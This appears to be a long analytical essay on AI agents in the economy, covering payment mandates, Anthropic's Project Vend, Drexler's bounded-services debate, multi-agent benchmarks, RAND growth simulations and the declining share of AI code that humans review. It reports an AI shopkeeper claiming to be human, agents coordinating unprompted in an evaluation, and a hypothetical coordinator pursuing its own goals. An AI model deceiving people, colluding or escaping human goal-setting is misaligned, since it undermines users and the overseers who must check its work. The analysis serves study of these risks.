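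A request to buy shoes or concert tickets has an end. To keep such requests from continuing indefinitely, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. It also recommends, but doesn't require, the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. The documentation's sample mandate gives the agent exactly one hour to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers.

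The same version of AP2 also lets a user authorise an agent to reuse a payment mandate daily, weekly, every two weeks, monthly, quarterly, yearly or on demand. She can cap the number of purchases. She can also set a total budget, which would keep the resource bound in place even if the dates were open. The designers haven't fully worked out how this fits with the rule against reusing mandates. In the part of the protocol that governs which items an agent may buy, one open mandate can't yet cover several orders, though according to the documentation later extensions could allow it.

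AP2 can therefore support either kind of request. A mandate that names the paper, the shop, the total budget and the end date describes a year-long bounded service, while a monthly mandate with no end date is a standing instruction. Whoever fills in the form chooses between them, and leaving a field blank is easier than deciding on a limit.

The signed records would at least supply missing evidence about who asks for what, since they link each purchase to the person who authorised it. But a six-year-old signature doesn't prove that the person still wants the goods. The chain from signature to purchase could also get longer. AP2 notes that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate on to another, though the current version doesn't cover this.

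### An AI shopkeeper told to make a profit

Anthropic has tested giving an AI system a whole small business to run instead of a shopping list. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes from the prompt, which told Claude that it owned a vending machine and that "your task is to generate profits from it". Claude would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the company's messaging system and control prices.

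This is most of the loop from the oak example, with memory, money and the freedom to decide what to sell. The instruction is much closer to "grow this fund" than to "reorder paper". The limits came from the surroundings. The machine held about 10 items per slot, the prompt included a warning against orders much larger than the storage space, and people decided how long the trial would last.

The shopkeeper, which Anthropic called Claudius, lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be human. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run a vending business, but expected better models and a better set-up to correct most of the failures.

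Anthropic published the second phase in December 2025. By then the project had newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), better tools, and shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business had become profitable. People could still manipulate the AI, and it made legal errors. Without strict guidelines, it tended to be too friendly and to lack business sense.

The tungsten cubes are odd evidence about decoupling, because the first shopkeeper was told to pursue profit but gave people what they asked for, even when it lost money. The table manufacturer did the opposite, following the profit and abandoning its customers. But a business owner would regard the shopkeeper's generosity as a fault, and Anthropic had largely corrected it within six months. The experiment also couldn't show whether a more competent shopkeeper would abandon human customers for better-paying machines, because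 the office lunchroom had no machine customers.

### How long agents work without a human turn

One way to track the move from services to agents is to measure how much an AI system does between human messages. Anthropic, for example, found that a typical article written with Claude Code takes a single human prompt. Such measures show how much an agent can do from a single request, but they can miss standing instructions almost entirely.

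A coding agent might work for eight hours on one request and then stop, while a stock checker might run for two seconds every hour for five years. The stock checker would run 43,800 times but for only about 24 hours in total, and no single run would attract attention. The coding agent is 14,400 times as autonomous if we measure the longest run, but the stock checker is more than 5,000 times as autonomous if we measure the time since a person last asked for anything.

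The second measure is a more direct test of whether production still follows from what people want. Weighting it by money would improve it further, because a forgotten instruction to buy paper matters less than one to build warehouses. A firm could calculate what share of its automated spending comes from instructions that nobody has confirmed in the past year, if it had recorded who gave each instruction and when.

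## Whether separate services merge into one system

The furniture firm could give its standing instructions to a dozen separate services, or to one system that designs, buys, prices and delivers. Drexler expects most services to stay separate. Several critics expect one system to do the work better. If they are right, firms would merge their services regardless of what anyone recommended.

Merging can mean at least four things, which the critics don't always keep apart.

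| What merges | At the furniture firm | What can still stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One trained network does the design, purchasing, pricing and delivery planning | Each job's task, budget and client |
| The product | One assistant handles all four jobs and passes information between them | The managers' decisions about what each job is for |
| The firm | One company owns the furniture maker, the sawmill and the haulier | The models and services inside the company |
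| Control over goals | One system decides what all four jobs should achieve and trades one off against another | Models, products and even firms |

Control over goals matters most for decoupling, because a system needs it before it can decide to switch from making tables to making racking. The other kinds of merging matter mainly because they can make this kind easier or hide it. For example, if the furniture maker buys the sawmill, its orders for oak no longer produce invoices that an outsider could trace.

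### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that runs all of a firm's purchasing needs knowledge of suppliers, contracts and exchange rates, and it could do a lot of damage. A service that only compares two quotes is harmless, but the firm would need thousands like it and some way to fit them together.

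Ngo doubts that services can be both strong enough to combine and simple enough to check, partly because many complex tasks don't divide. His example is the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, and it kept changing as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

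He accepts that advanced AI may have parts. But he claims that parts whose roles people have specified, or can even understand, will lose to parts that form freely in training, because people don't know how the best thinking is organised. Calling any useful part a service would not help, because the lobes of a human brain would then be services too, and together they make an agent.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew a similar lesson from deep learning, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final result, had outperformed systems that engineers assembled from designed parts. Shah expected services to come first, but he also expected a single general agent to do better than them at most tasks once someone could build one.

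Drexler responds to this in his report, arguing that end-to-end training works well within a task, but a general system has many tasks, with different inputs and different measures of success. He finds it implausible that training one system by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Separately trained parts can also supply knowledge that training on a single task wouldn't. For example, children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a car that learned only from driving might be unprepared for a child chasing a ball. He adds that engineers in practice combine components that already work, rather than cutting up a single mind as critics imagine.

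Part of this reply has since been weakened, because language models learned conversation, law and programming in one training process. The ball example now seems to favor a broad model, since a system that has learned about playgrounds and roads together can already predict what the child might do.

Ngo's point about shared faculties explains why models merged. People use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks, and AI services might too. Suppose every service needs 100 units of training to learn language and everyday facts, plus 2 units for its own speciality. Training fifty separate services would take 50 × 102 = 5,100 units, while training one shared model with fifty specialities would take 100 + 50 × 2 = 200 units.

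He also imagines a shared system that learns new tasks as quickly as a person does, without retraining. He thinks such a system would be the kind of general agent that people worry about, rather than a service. The cost savings from sharing a model don't imply that services will turn into such an agent, since fifty clients can share a model and each still get only what they asked for. But if a system can learn new tasks quickly, its lack of a skill is no longer a safeguard.

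His last technical point is that the service coordinating the others needs a broad understanding of the world to combine modules for an unfamiliar task. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes (the stretches of activity over which training scores a system), because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor the results. If the coordinator had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

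Drexler's model includes a service that coordinates the others and gives clients a single seamless interface. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this coordinator out of bounded services too, and that he and Drexler would then disagree only about how well it could compete.

For an economy, the coordinator is the most worrying part of the argument, because it would control the goals. Its behavior could depend on the length of its training episodes. A coordinator scored on each table delivered would learn to deliver tables. One scored on five years of profit would learn to do whatever raises profit over that period, which might mean dropping tables in the second year.

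Ngo also gives weaker reasons, such as that humans are the only known general intelligence and are agents with open-ended goals. But he is broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people at most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single superhuman system exists. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them, without understanding law as they do. Much of the economy could therefore be automated while services were still separate, and the question of who sets their goals would arise then, whether or not they merged later.

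### Tools that choose their own actions

Gwern argues more generally that almost any AI does its job better if it can choose its own actions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tool AIs, which compute an answer and leave the action to a person, with agent AIs, which act. Part of the argument is economic, since agents avoid the delays of relying on a person. The more original argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because learning to choose actions helps a system choose which parts of an input to study, how long to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run.

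A system can learn much better if it chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find the humidity at which an oak panel starts to warp, to within one percentage point. It may need about a hundred tests if the humidities are random, but only seven if it chooses each one to halve the remaining range. Gwern's best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from those games.

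Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for exploration to improve its results. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

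Most of these choices take place inside a bounded task. One of Gwern's main examples is attention, which lets a translation system concentrate on the most relevant words, but the translation still ends with the last sentence. Likewise, the humidity tests end after the seventh. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect services that choose their own computations and experiments, but much less reason to think that a firm gains by letting the system choose whether to work with oak.

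The proof has a similar gap. Giving a system more options can't lower the best score it could reach, but it can leave the client worse off if the score doesn't quite measure what she wants. For example, a purchasing service that must match its orders to the sales forecast could do so perfectly by changing the forecast, if it were allowed to.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead compares a language model to a forklift, which has no plans but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. A model trained to predict text could similarly add intelligence to the person or AI using it. Barak accepts that people will build useful agents. But a model can't go through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time, so he expects most of the learning to come from prediction. For a stock-trading agent built on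 GPT-4, he estimates that the predictor would account for 99.9 per cent of the computing, with a thin layer on top to make it an agent.

Commenters replied that a good predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition rewards whoever does it. Barak didn't dispute that this could be done. His figure is also from 2023, before developers began to use much more computing power for training by trial and error.

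Even if the figure still held, it would be weak evidence about control. A forklift's driver weighs a small fraction of what the forklift does but decides where it goes. The thin layer on Barak's trading agent likewise contains the instruction to make money. His picture does make it less likely that one superintelligence will be in charge of everything, because many agents with competing aims can use the same model, but he says this might not be safer. It gives no reason to think decoupling is less likely, since Alexander described roughly this kind of economy, with many competing firms sharing the same excellent model.

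### Large firms and self-driving cars

Hanson thought the critics were repeating an old mistake. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Most scholars today, he writes, don't think unregulated firms would become so large.

Hanson calls a task lumpy if splitting it between suppliers would make it much less efficient. This differs from lumpy innovation, where one project makes a huge advance all at once. Economists have long studied lumpy tasks as the choice to "make or buy". Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their central decisions, or what is hard to describe in a contract, and buy the rest. A furniture manufacturer, for example, buys electricity and screws but probably designs its own tables. Hanson expects AI services to follow this pattern. He notes that even the best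 machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and expects much larger systems to need more. He suggests that anyone afraid of giant AI firms start by removing existing incentives for size, such as the fixed cost of complying with regulations and taxes that fall on trade between firms but not within them.

The history of firms is weaker evidence about AI models than about firms, because a second factory costs about as much as the first, while a second copy of a trained model costs almost nothing. One model could therefore spread through a whole economy even if firms stayed small.

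Hanson was also answering a different fear, that a few powerful systems would take over. If he is right, power stays dispersed, but production could still decouple from human demand, as in Alexander's example, where the steelmaker and robot maker are separate companies. When firms buy more and make less themselves, the chains of requests between them get longer, but those chains need not lead back to a household.

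The writer Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes as a partly persuaded reader, proposed testing Drexler's view of modularity by counting the independently trained modules in a self-driving car's main driving software. He expected more than ten if Drexler is right and fewer if not. McCluskey looked briefly for the answer in 2019 and found nothing clear.

It is a good test of how engineers build a car's software, and few writers on either side offered anything as specific. But it measures merging inside one product with one job, and the software's design doesn't determine who chooses the car's trips. A single network from camera to steering wheel would count against Drexler but could still take a passenger where she asked and stop, while a car with twenty modules would count in his favour even if it belonged to a fleet that chose its own trips.

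### One model, many parts

Ngo and Shah were largely right about models, since many products now run on the same one, but the products have kept more of their structure. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that once models are capable enough, further gains on long tasks depend increasingly on the design of the harness, the system around the model. The oak buyer's notes, triggers and payment card are a small harness.

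Many products divide the work among several agents, often copies of the same model with different instructions. These agents usually write to each other in ordinary language, so a person can read their messages. Drexler wanted something close to this arrangement. Ngo expected it to be uncompetitive, and researchers have begun to test whether it is.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked alone and pooled their answers. In the other three, they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The experiment covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

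| Task | One agent succeeds | Best kind of team succeeds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% |

The financial work divided easily. One agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft task was a short sequence. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

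The difference averaged −0.3 per cent across all tasks and teams. However, the teams used 58 to 515 per cent more tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and the most elaborate teams used the most.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams less worthwhile on any given task, as Ngo would expect, though people may respond by setting harder tasks. The threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results and the AI models date from 2025 or earlier.

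Other comparisons have overstated the advantage of teams, often by comparing a team that makes many calls to a model with a single answer from one call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see whether teams still did better when the single model could also answer several times and take a vote. Of 123 cases in which a team had beaten a single answer, 53 no longer showed a gain. Against single models with repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also used less compute, because the debate began with the same five answers.

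Talking is expensive because every agent has to read what the others wrote. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a call's tokens that go into the answer instead of the question. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that comes to 10 + 10 = 20 answers.

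Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for the teams' poor showing. Suppose one agent reads some documents *D* and sends a summary *M* to another agent, which has to find the answer *A*. Information theory guarantees that

*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents in three families of models matched or beat teams that had the same budget for reasoning. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when a long text confuses one agent, or when someone pays for more computing.

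Extra computing doesn't always help, though. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, much like the planner and executor that could run a furniture firm's long projects. With the same number of model calls as a single agent, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference easily explained by chance. When the team used two to three times as much computing as the single agent, both scored 73.9 per cent.

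The case for splitting up work is strongest for very long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps (*e*⁻¹⁰). *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which compares the problems caused by an overcrowded context with those caused by handing work over, cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps. No single agent had come close to doing this. But teams can also grow too large. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and in larger teams coordination raised the number.

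The experiments support Ngo's view that dividing a task has drawbacks, and show that their size depends heavily on the task. They are much weaker evidence about whether open-ended agents will replace bounded services. A single agent that completes one financial analysis and stops is still a bounded service, and it may be easier to supervise than a team of six. Kim and colleagues also built their teams from general models, so their results can't show how a team of trained specialists would perform.

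The tests also differ from an economy because agents in most of them start with the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can't add information when everyone has already seen all of it. In a market, the household knows its kitchen, the sawmill knows its stock, and neither wants to hand all its records to the other. This gives firms a reason to keep services separate that wouldn't show up in benchmark scores. It is less clear whether AI agents are good at pooling what they separately know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among agents running an open-weight model, their debate scored worse than random guessing among the four options.

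### Services that act as one without merging

Services can also behave like a single agent while remaining separate in every way the table lists. In section 14.8 of his report, Drexler warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

Suppose the furniture firm runs two services every Monday. The stock service orders enough oak to make 10 per cent more tables than the firm sold the week before, so that the firm never runs out. The sales service finds buyers for whatever the firm has made. Both finish by the evening, and neither has growth as a goal. But each week's sales determine the next oak order, and the sales service then sells all the tables made from it, so output grows by 10 per cent a week. It would double about every seven weeks and be 142 times as large after a year. Households would stop buying long before then, so the sales service would have to find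 other buyers, perhaps automated warehouses that can use tables as shelves.

No system controls the firm's goals in this example, yet the firm expands and stops serving its human customers, much as it did under an AI manager told to raise output. Keeping the services separate would not have prevented this. Merging them might have helped, because a single system with information about both jobs could have noticed that the tables no longer went to people.

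More capable systems may coordinate in far more complex ways than two simple rules responding to each other's outputs. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated without being asked.

Drexler recommends that engineers work out how to design stable, reliable and transparent combinations of services, and that other researchers treat a combination as if it were an agent and ask what it would do. At the furniture firm, an engineer who checked the two services separately would find that each did its job. Someone who asked what the pair seemed to be aiming at could see the answer in a month of output, which had risen by 46 per cent although nobody had asked for more tables.

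## What it costs to keep AI to bounded tasks

Keeping services bounded takes human time, because people have to define tasks, set budgets and check results. At the furniture firm, someone has to notice that output has risen by 46 per cent and ask why. A firm has a reason to stop keeping its services bounded when this work costs more than it saves. Across a whole economy, keeping services bounded could slow growth.

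### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, simulates two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI agents do the work themselves, at least as well as people, and firms can add agents by buying computing power.

Output in Tool World depends on physical capital *K*, the level of technology *A* and the number of human workers *L*:

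*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Agent World, *N* agents join the workforce, and each does the work of ω people:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^0.65

With one agent for every worker and ω = 1, the workforce would in effect double, and output would rise by 57 per cent (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57) before any improvement in technology.

Research raises the level of technology, *A*, by λ*RA*^0.45 each year, where *R* is research effort and λ is a constant chosen so that *A* initially grows by 0.9 per cent a year. The growth rate of technology is therefore λ*R*/*A*^0.55, which falls as *A* rises, because ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, it takes about 46 per cent more research effort to sustain the same growth. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, but after that *R* grows only as fast as the number of researchers. In Agent World, agents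 can do research too, and each does as much as 1 to 20 people.

The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy buys. Sytsma assumes that the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP on computing and that the price of computing falls by 15 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. Each unit of computing power runs between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise the number of agents per unit, which is how the model represents self-replicating AI.

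Sytsma took the values for capital, depreciation and population growth from economic data. Nobody has such data for advanced agents, so Sytsma drew the values for agents from wide ranges and ran the model 1,000 times.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045, relative to no new AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
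| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). By 2045 its economy is on average about 3.6 times as large. Sytsma elsewhere rounds this to three times or nearly four. Tool World grows faster in about 2 per cent of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

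The ratio of 3.6 is higher than in a typical run. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. A few runs in which Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude larger pull up the average. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run, and the range for that number spans a factor of a thousand.

### What the growth gap measures

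Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, because the number of people limits growth in Tool World by definition and Agent World removes that limit. The model assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy adjusts to them without unemployment or political resistance. It also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes. Sytsma expects Agent World would grow much more slowly if agents needed people to work alongside them.

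The larger difficulty for the services picture is that Tool World is not an economy of bounded services. Its AI adds nothing directly to production, so it has no place for a service that saws oak for forty minutes without anyone holding the wood. Drexler's services finish whole tasks, so they would count as agents in Sytsma's equations. The term ω*N* measures how much work AI does, not whether the AI chooses its own next task. Even the replication is only a rise in the number of agents as computing gets cheaper, and firms could order each of those agents for a limited job.

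Most of the 3.8 points therefore measure the value of automating work, which an economy of bounded AI services could also gain. The bounds account only for what that economy loses by having people request, limit and check the work. That loss could be a small part of the gap or most of it, depending on how much human attention the bounds need and how much these steps slow everything else down.

Sytsma calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the full gap in growth through 2045. The lower figure applies to a society that strongly dislikes risk. If the gap continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times. These are large sums, but a society that saw a serious chance of catastrophe in Agent World might well accept the slower growth. It might not wait, though,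 because in the model, enabling agents to begin replicating a month sooner is worth about 5 per cent of GDP.

No single firm faces these sums, however. The furniture firm decides whether to pay someone to check its purchase orders.

### When human review pays

Suppose a purchasing service writes orders for oak, and a person can check each one before it goes out. Checking costs *c* per order and catches a share *d* of the errors. Each error that gets through costs the firm *H*. If a share *e* of orders contain an error, checking saves *edH* per order on average, so it pays when

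*e* > *c* / (*dH*)

With *c* = $3, *d* = 0.9 and *H* = $200, the threshold is 3/180, or about 1.7 per cent.

If the service gets 5 per cent of its orders wrong, checking 1,000 orders costs $3,000 and prevents 45 errors that would have cost $9,000. If a better service gets only 1 per cent wrong, the same check prevents nine errors that would have cost $1,800, so the firm saves $1,200 by skipping it. Better AI therefore removes the firm's financial reason to review orders, even though nobody has decided that the service should have more freedom.

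The firm would have reason to keep checking only if errors became more expensive. *H* has to exceed $333 at an error rate of 1 per cent, and $3,333 at 0.1 per cent. Better AI may also make review less effective, because the remaining errors are harder to find. If checking took twice as long and caught only 60 per cent of errors, the error rate above which it is worthwhile would rise from 1.7 to 5 per cent while the actual error rate was falling.

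Review can still be worthwhile for two reasons. First, firms give better AI larger jobs, in which mistakes cost more. A $300 review of a contract on which an error costs $50,000 pays as long as the error rate is above about 0.7 per cent. Second, firms can concentrate review on the riskiest work. Suppose the average error rate is 1 per cent, but software can identify a tenth of orders with an error rate of 5.5 per cent. Checking only those 100 out of 1,000 orders costs $300 and saves about $990. So review may shrink to a small share of decisions without disappearing.

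A more serious problem is that *H* includes only the harm the firm has to pay for. If a bad order costs the firm $200 and other people $400, review benefits society as a whole at any error rate above about 0.6 per cent, but the firm stops reviewing once the rate falls below 1.7 per cent. Legal liability could close this gap by making the firm pay the other $400.

Decoupling is even harder to fit into *H*. When the purchasing service buys steel for warehouse racking instead of oak for tables, and the racking earns more, the firm has lost nothing, and a reviewer who checked every order would still approve this one. Private review protects the firm's own aims, so it keeps production tied to human wants only to the extent that those aims do.

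Other bounds are much cheaper than review. If the oak buyer makes 250 purchases a year, checking them all costs $750. Asking a manager once a year whether the firm still wants the oak takes a few minutes, and a cap on total spending costs almost nothing until the firm reaches it. A firm might therefore stop checking individual results long before it has a good financial reason to drop end dates and budgets.

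### Reviewers who couldn't keep up

Software companies already face the choice about review, because AI writes code faster than their staff can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The average more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI contributed to about 90 per cent of them.

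Some of that rise had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. They also checked whether developers were only splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the typical change had become larger.

The number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

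Because the total number of changes grew so much, these percentages imply that the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The company kept its human reviewers but let about two-fifths of the added changes through without human review.

By the measures available, the company lost little by doing so. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. For many routine changes, the error rate may already have been below the review rule's threshold. But reversals and quick fixes are a narrow measure of *H*. They miss security holes, failures that customers notice and code that becomes hard to maintain, some of which could take years to appear. The company was also unusually favourable to AI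 and set no limit on AI spending.

Other evidence suggests that the company was not alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Code changes traceable to AI were usually less likely than other changes to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. In the paper's survey of developers, those who used AI to help with reviews had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not. Adding an AI reviewer may therefore do little to help human reviewers unless the firm also lets them read less.

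### More code but few more releases

If human steps are slow, AI should speed up the early stages of a job more than the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and measured commits, the small bundles of changes programmers save as they work.

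Tools that suggest code as a programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (finished versions that people can install) rose by 30 per cent.

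App stores showed a similar pattern. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially for Apple devices and the Chrome browser, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users need time to find them. The second explanation would mean that the final limit on software was how much of it people wanted or had time to try.

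To explain the pattern, they model software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with new work. At a stage where AI produces *a* units, the useful amount is

min(*a*, φ*h*)

where *h* is the human time spent on review and φ is how much AI output a person can review per unit of time. If AI drafts 100 changes and people have time to check 20, the stage delivers 20. Better AI helps only if each draft takes less time to check.

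How much an improvement at one stage helps the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, extra code is useless without extra review. Demirer and colleagues estimate a low elasticity of 0.25. At that elasticity, if each extra 1 per cent of code at first raised a stage's output by half a per cent, an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by at most 26 per cent if people did no more work there.

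This is good evidence that human steps have limited the gains so far, but weaker evidence that they must always do so. In the model, AI output is useless until someone reviews it, but He and colleagues studied a company that accepted a lot of unreviewed work without an obvious fall in quality. The agents that worked alone also couldn't publish releases, so part of the shortfall reflects what their makers allowed them to do. Counting releases also misses any increase in how much each one contains.

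The two studies together have mixed implications for firms deciding whether to keep people in the process. Human review holds up work that AI has sped up, so a firm that drops it can gain a great deal. The gap between the 180 per cent rise in commits and the 30 per cent rise in releases could be read as what firms still stand to gain by dropping human steps.

### The last human task

Growth economists have worked out what happens when this pattern holds across an economy. They call the tasks that hold back all the others weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that every task is essential and that abundance in one can't fully make up for scarcity in another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

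(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use σ = 0.3, close to the estimate for software. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in all the thinking work that people could do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth.

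In the formula, people stay in their old tasks. But if AI took over design and purchasing, some designers and buyers could move to work that still needed people, including review. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, gives a limit that allows for this. Research capacity can grow by a factor of at most (1 − *s*)^(−1 / (1 − σ)) if computing power is unlimited and all the researchers work on the share 1 − *s* of tasks that AI can't do. Applied to a whole economy of equally important tasks with σ = 0.3, the two formulas give very different limits.

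| Share of tasks automated | Limit on output if people stay in their old tasks | Limit if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | None | None |

The right-hand column suggests that letting people keep some decisions might reduce output little for decades. An economy that reserved 5 per cent of its tasks for people could in principle become 72 times as productive, whereas Agent World's average growth would only about triple output in 20 years. But the calculation assumes that a sawmill worker can retrain at once to check contracts and do it as well as anyone else. The left-hand column assumes that nobody retrains, and a real economy would fall somewhere between the two.

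In both columns, the incentive to drop the bounds also grows as automation advances. Going from 95 to 99 per cent doubles the limit even if nobody moves, and going to 100 per cent removes it. One more approval hardly matters when most of a firm's work is slow, but it may account for nearly all the waiting when everything else takes seconds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies human verification as the final weak link for this reason, and argues that the last 1 per cent of oversight could hold back growth even after AI had taken over the other 99 per cent.

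By the same logic, errors become more expensive, which gives firms a reason to keep checking. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link in a chain can be very costly, so weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. This raises *H* in the review rule. A wrong oak order does more damage when it stops a workshop that would otherwise have made a thousand tables that day. How far this offsets the cost of waiting depends on whether the firm itself bears the damage.

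Economists disagree about how soon the pressure would become strong. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. Keeping 3 per cent of tasks human permanently makes almost no difference for the first 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive and income goes to infinity around 2060, but only if AI automates the last weak links. The slow case already looks doubtful for software, because AI went from writing few of one company's code changes to writing most of them in under a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

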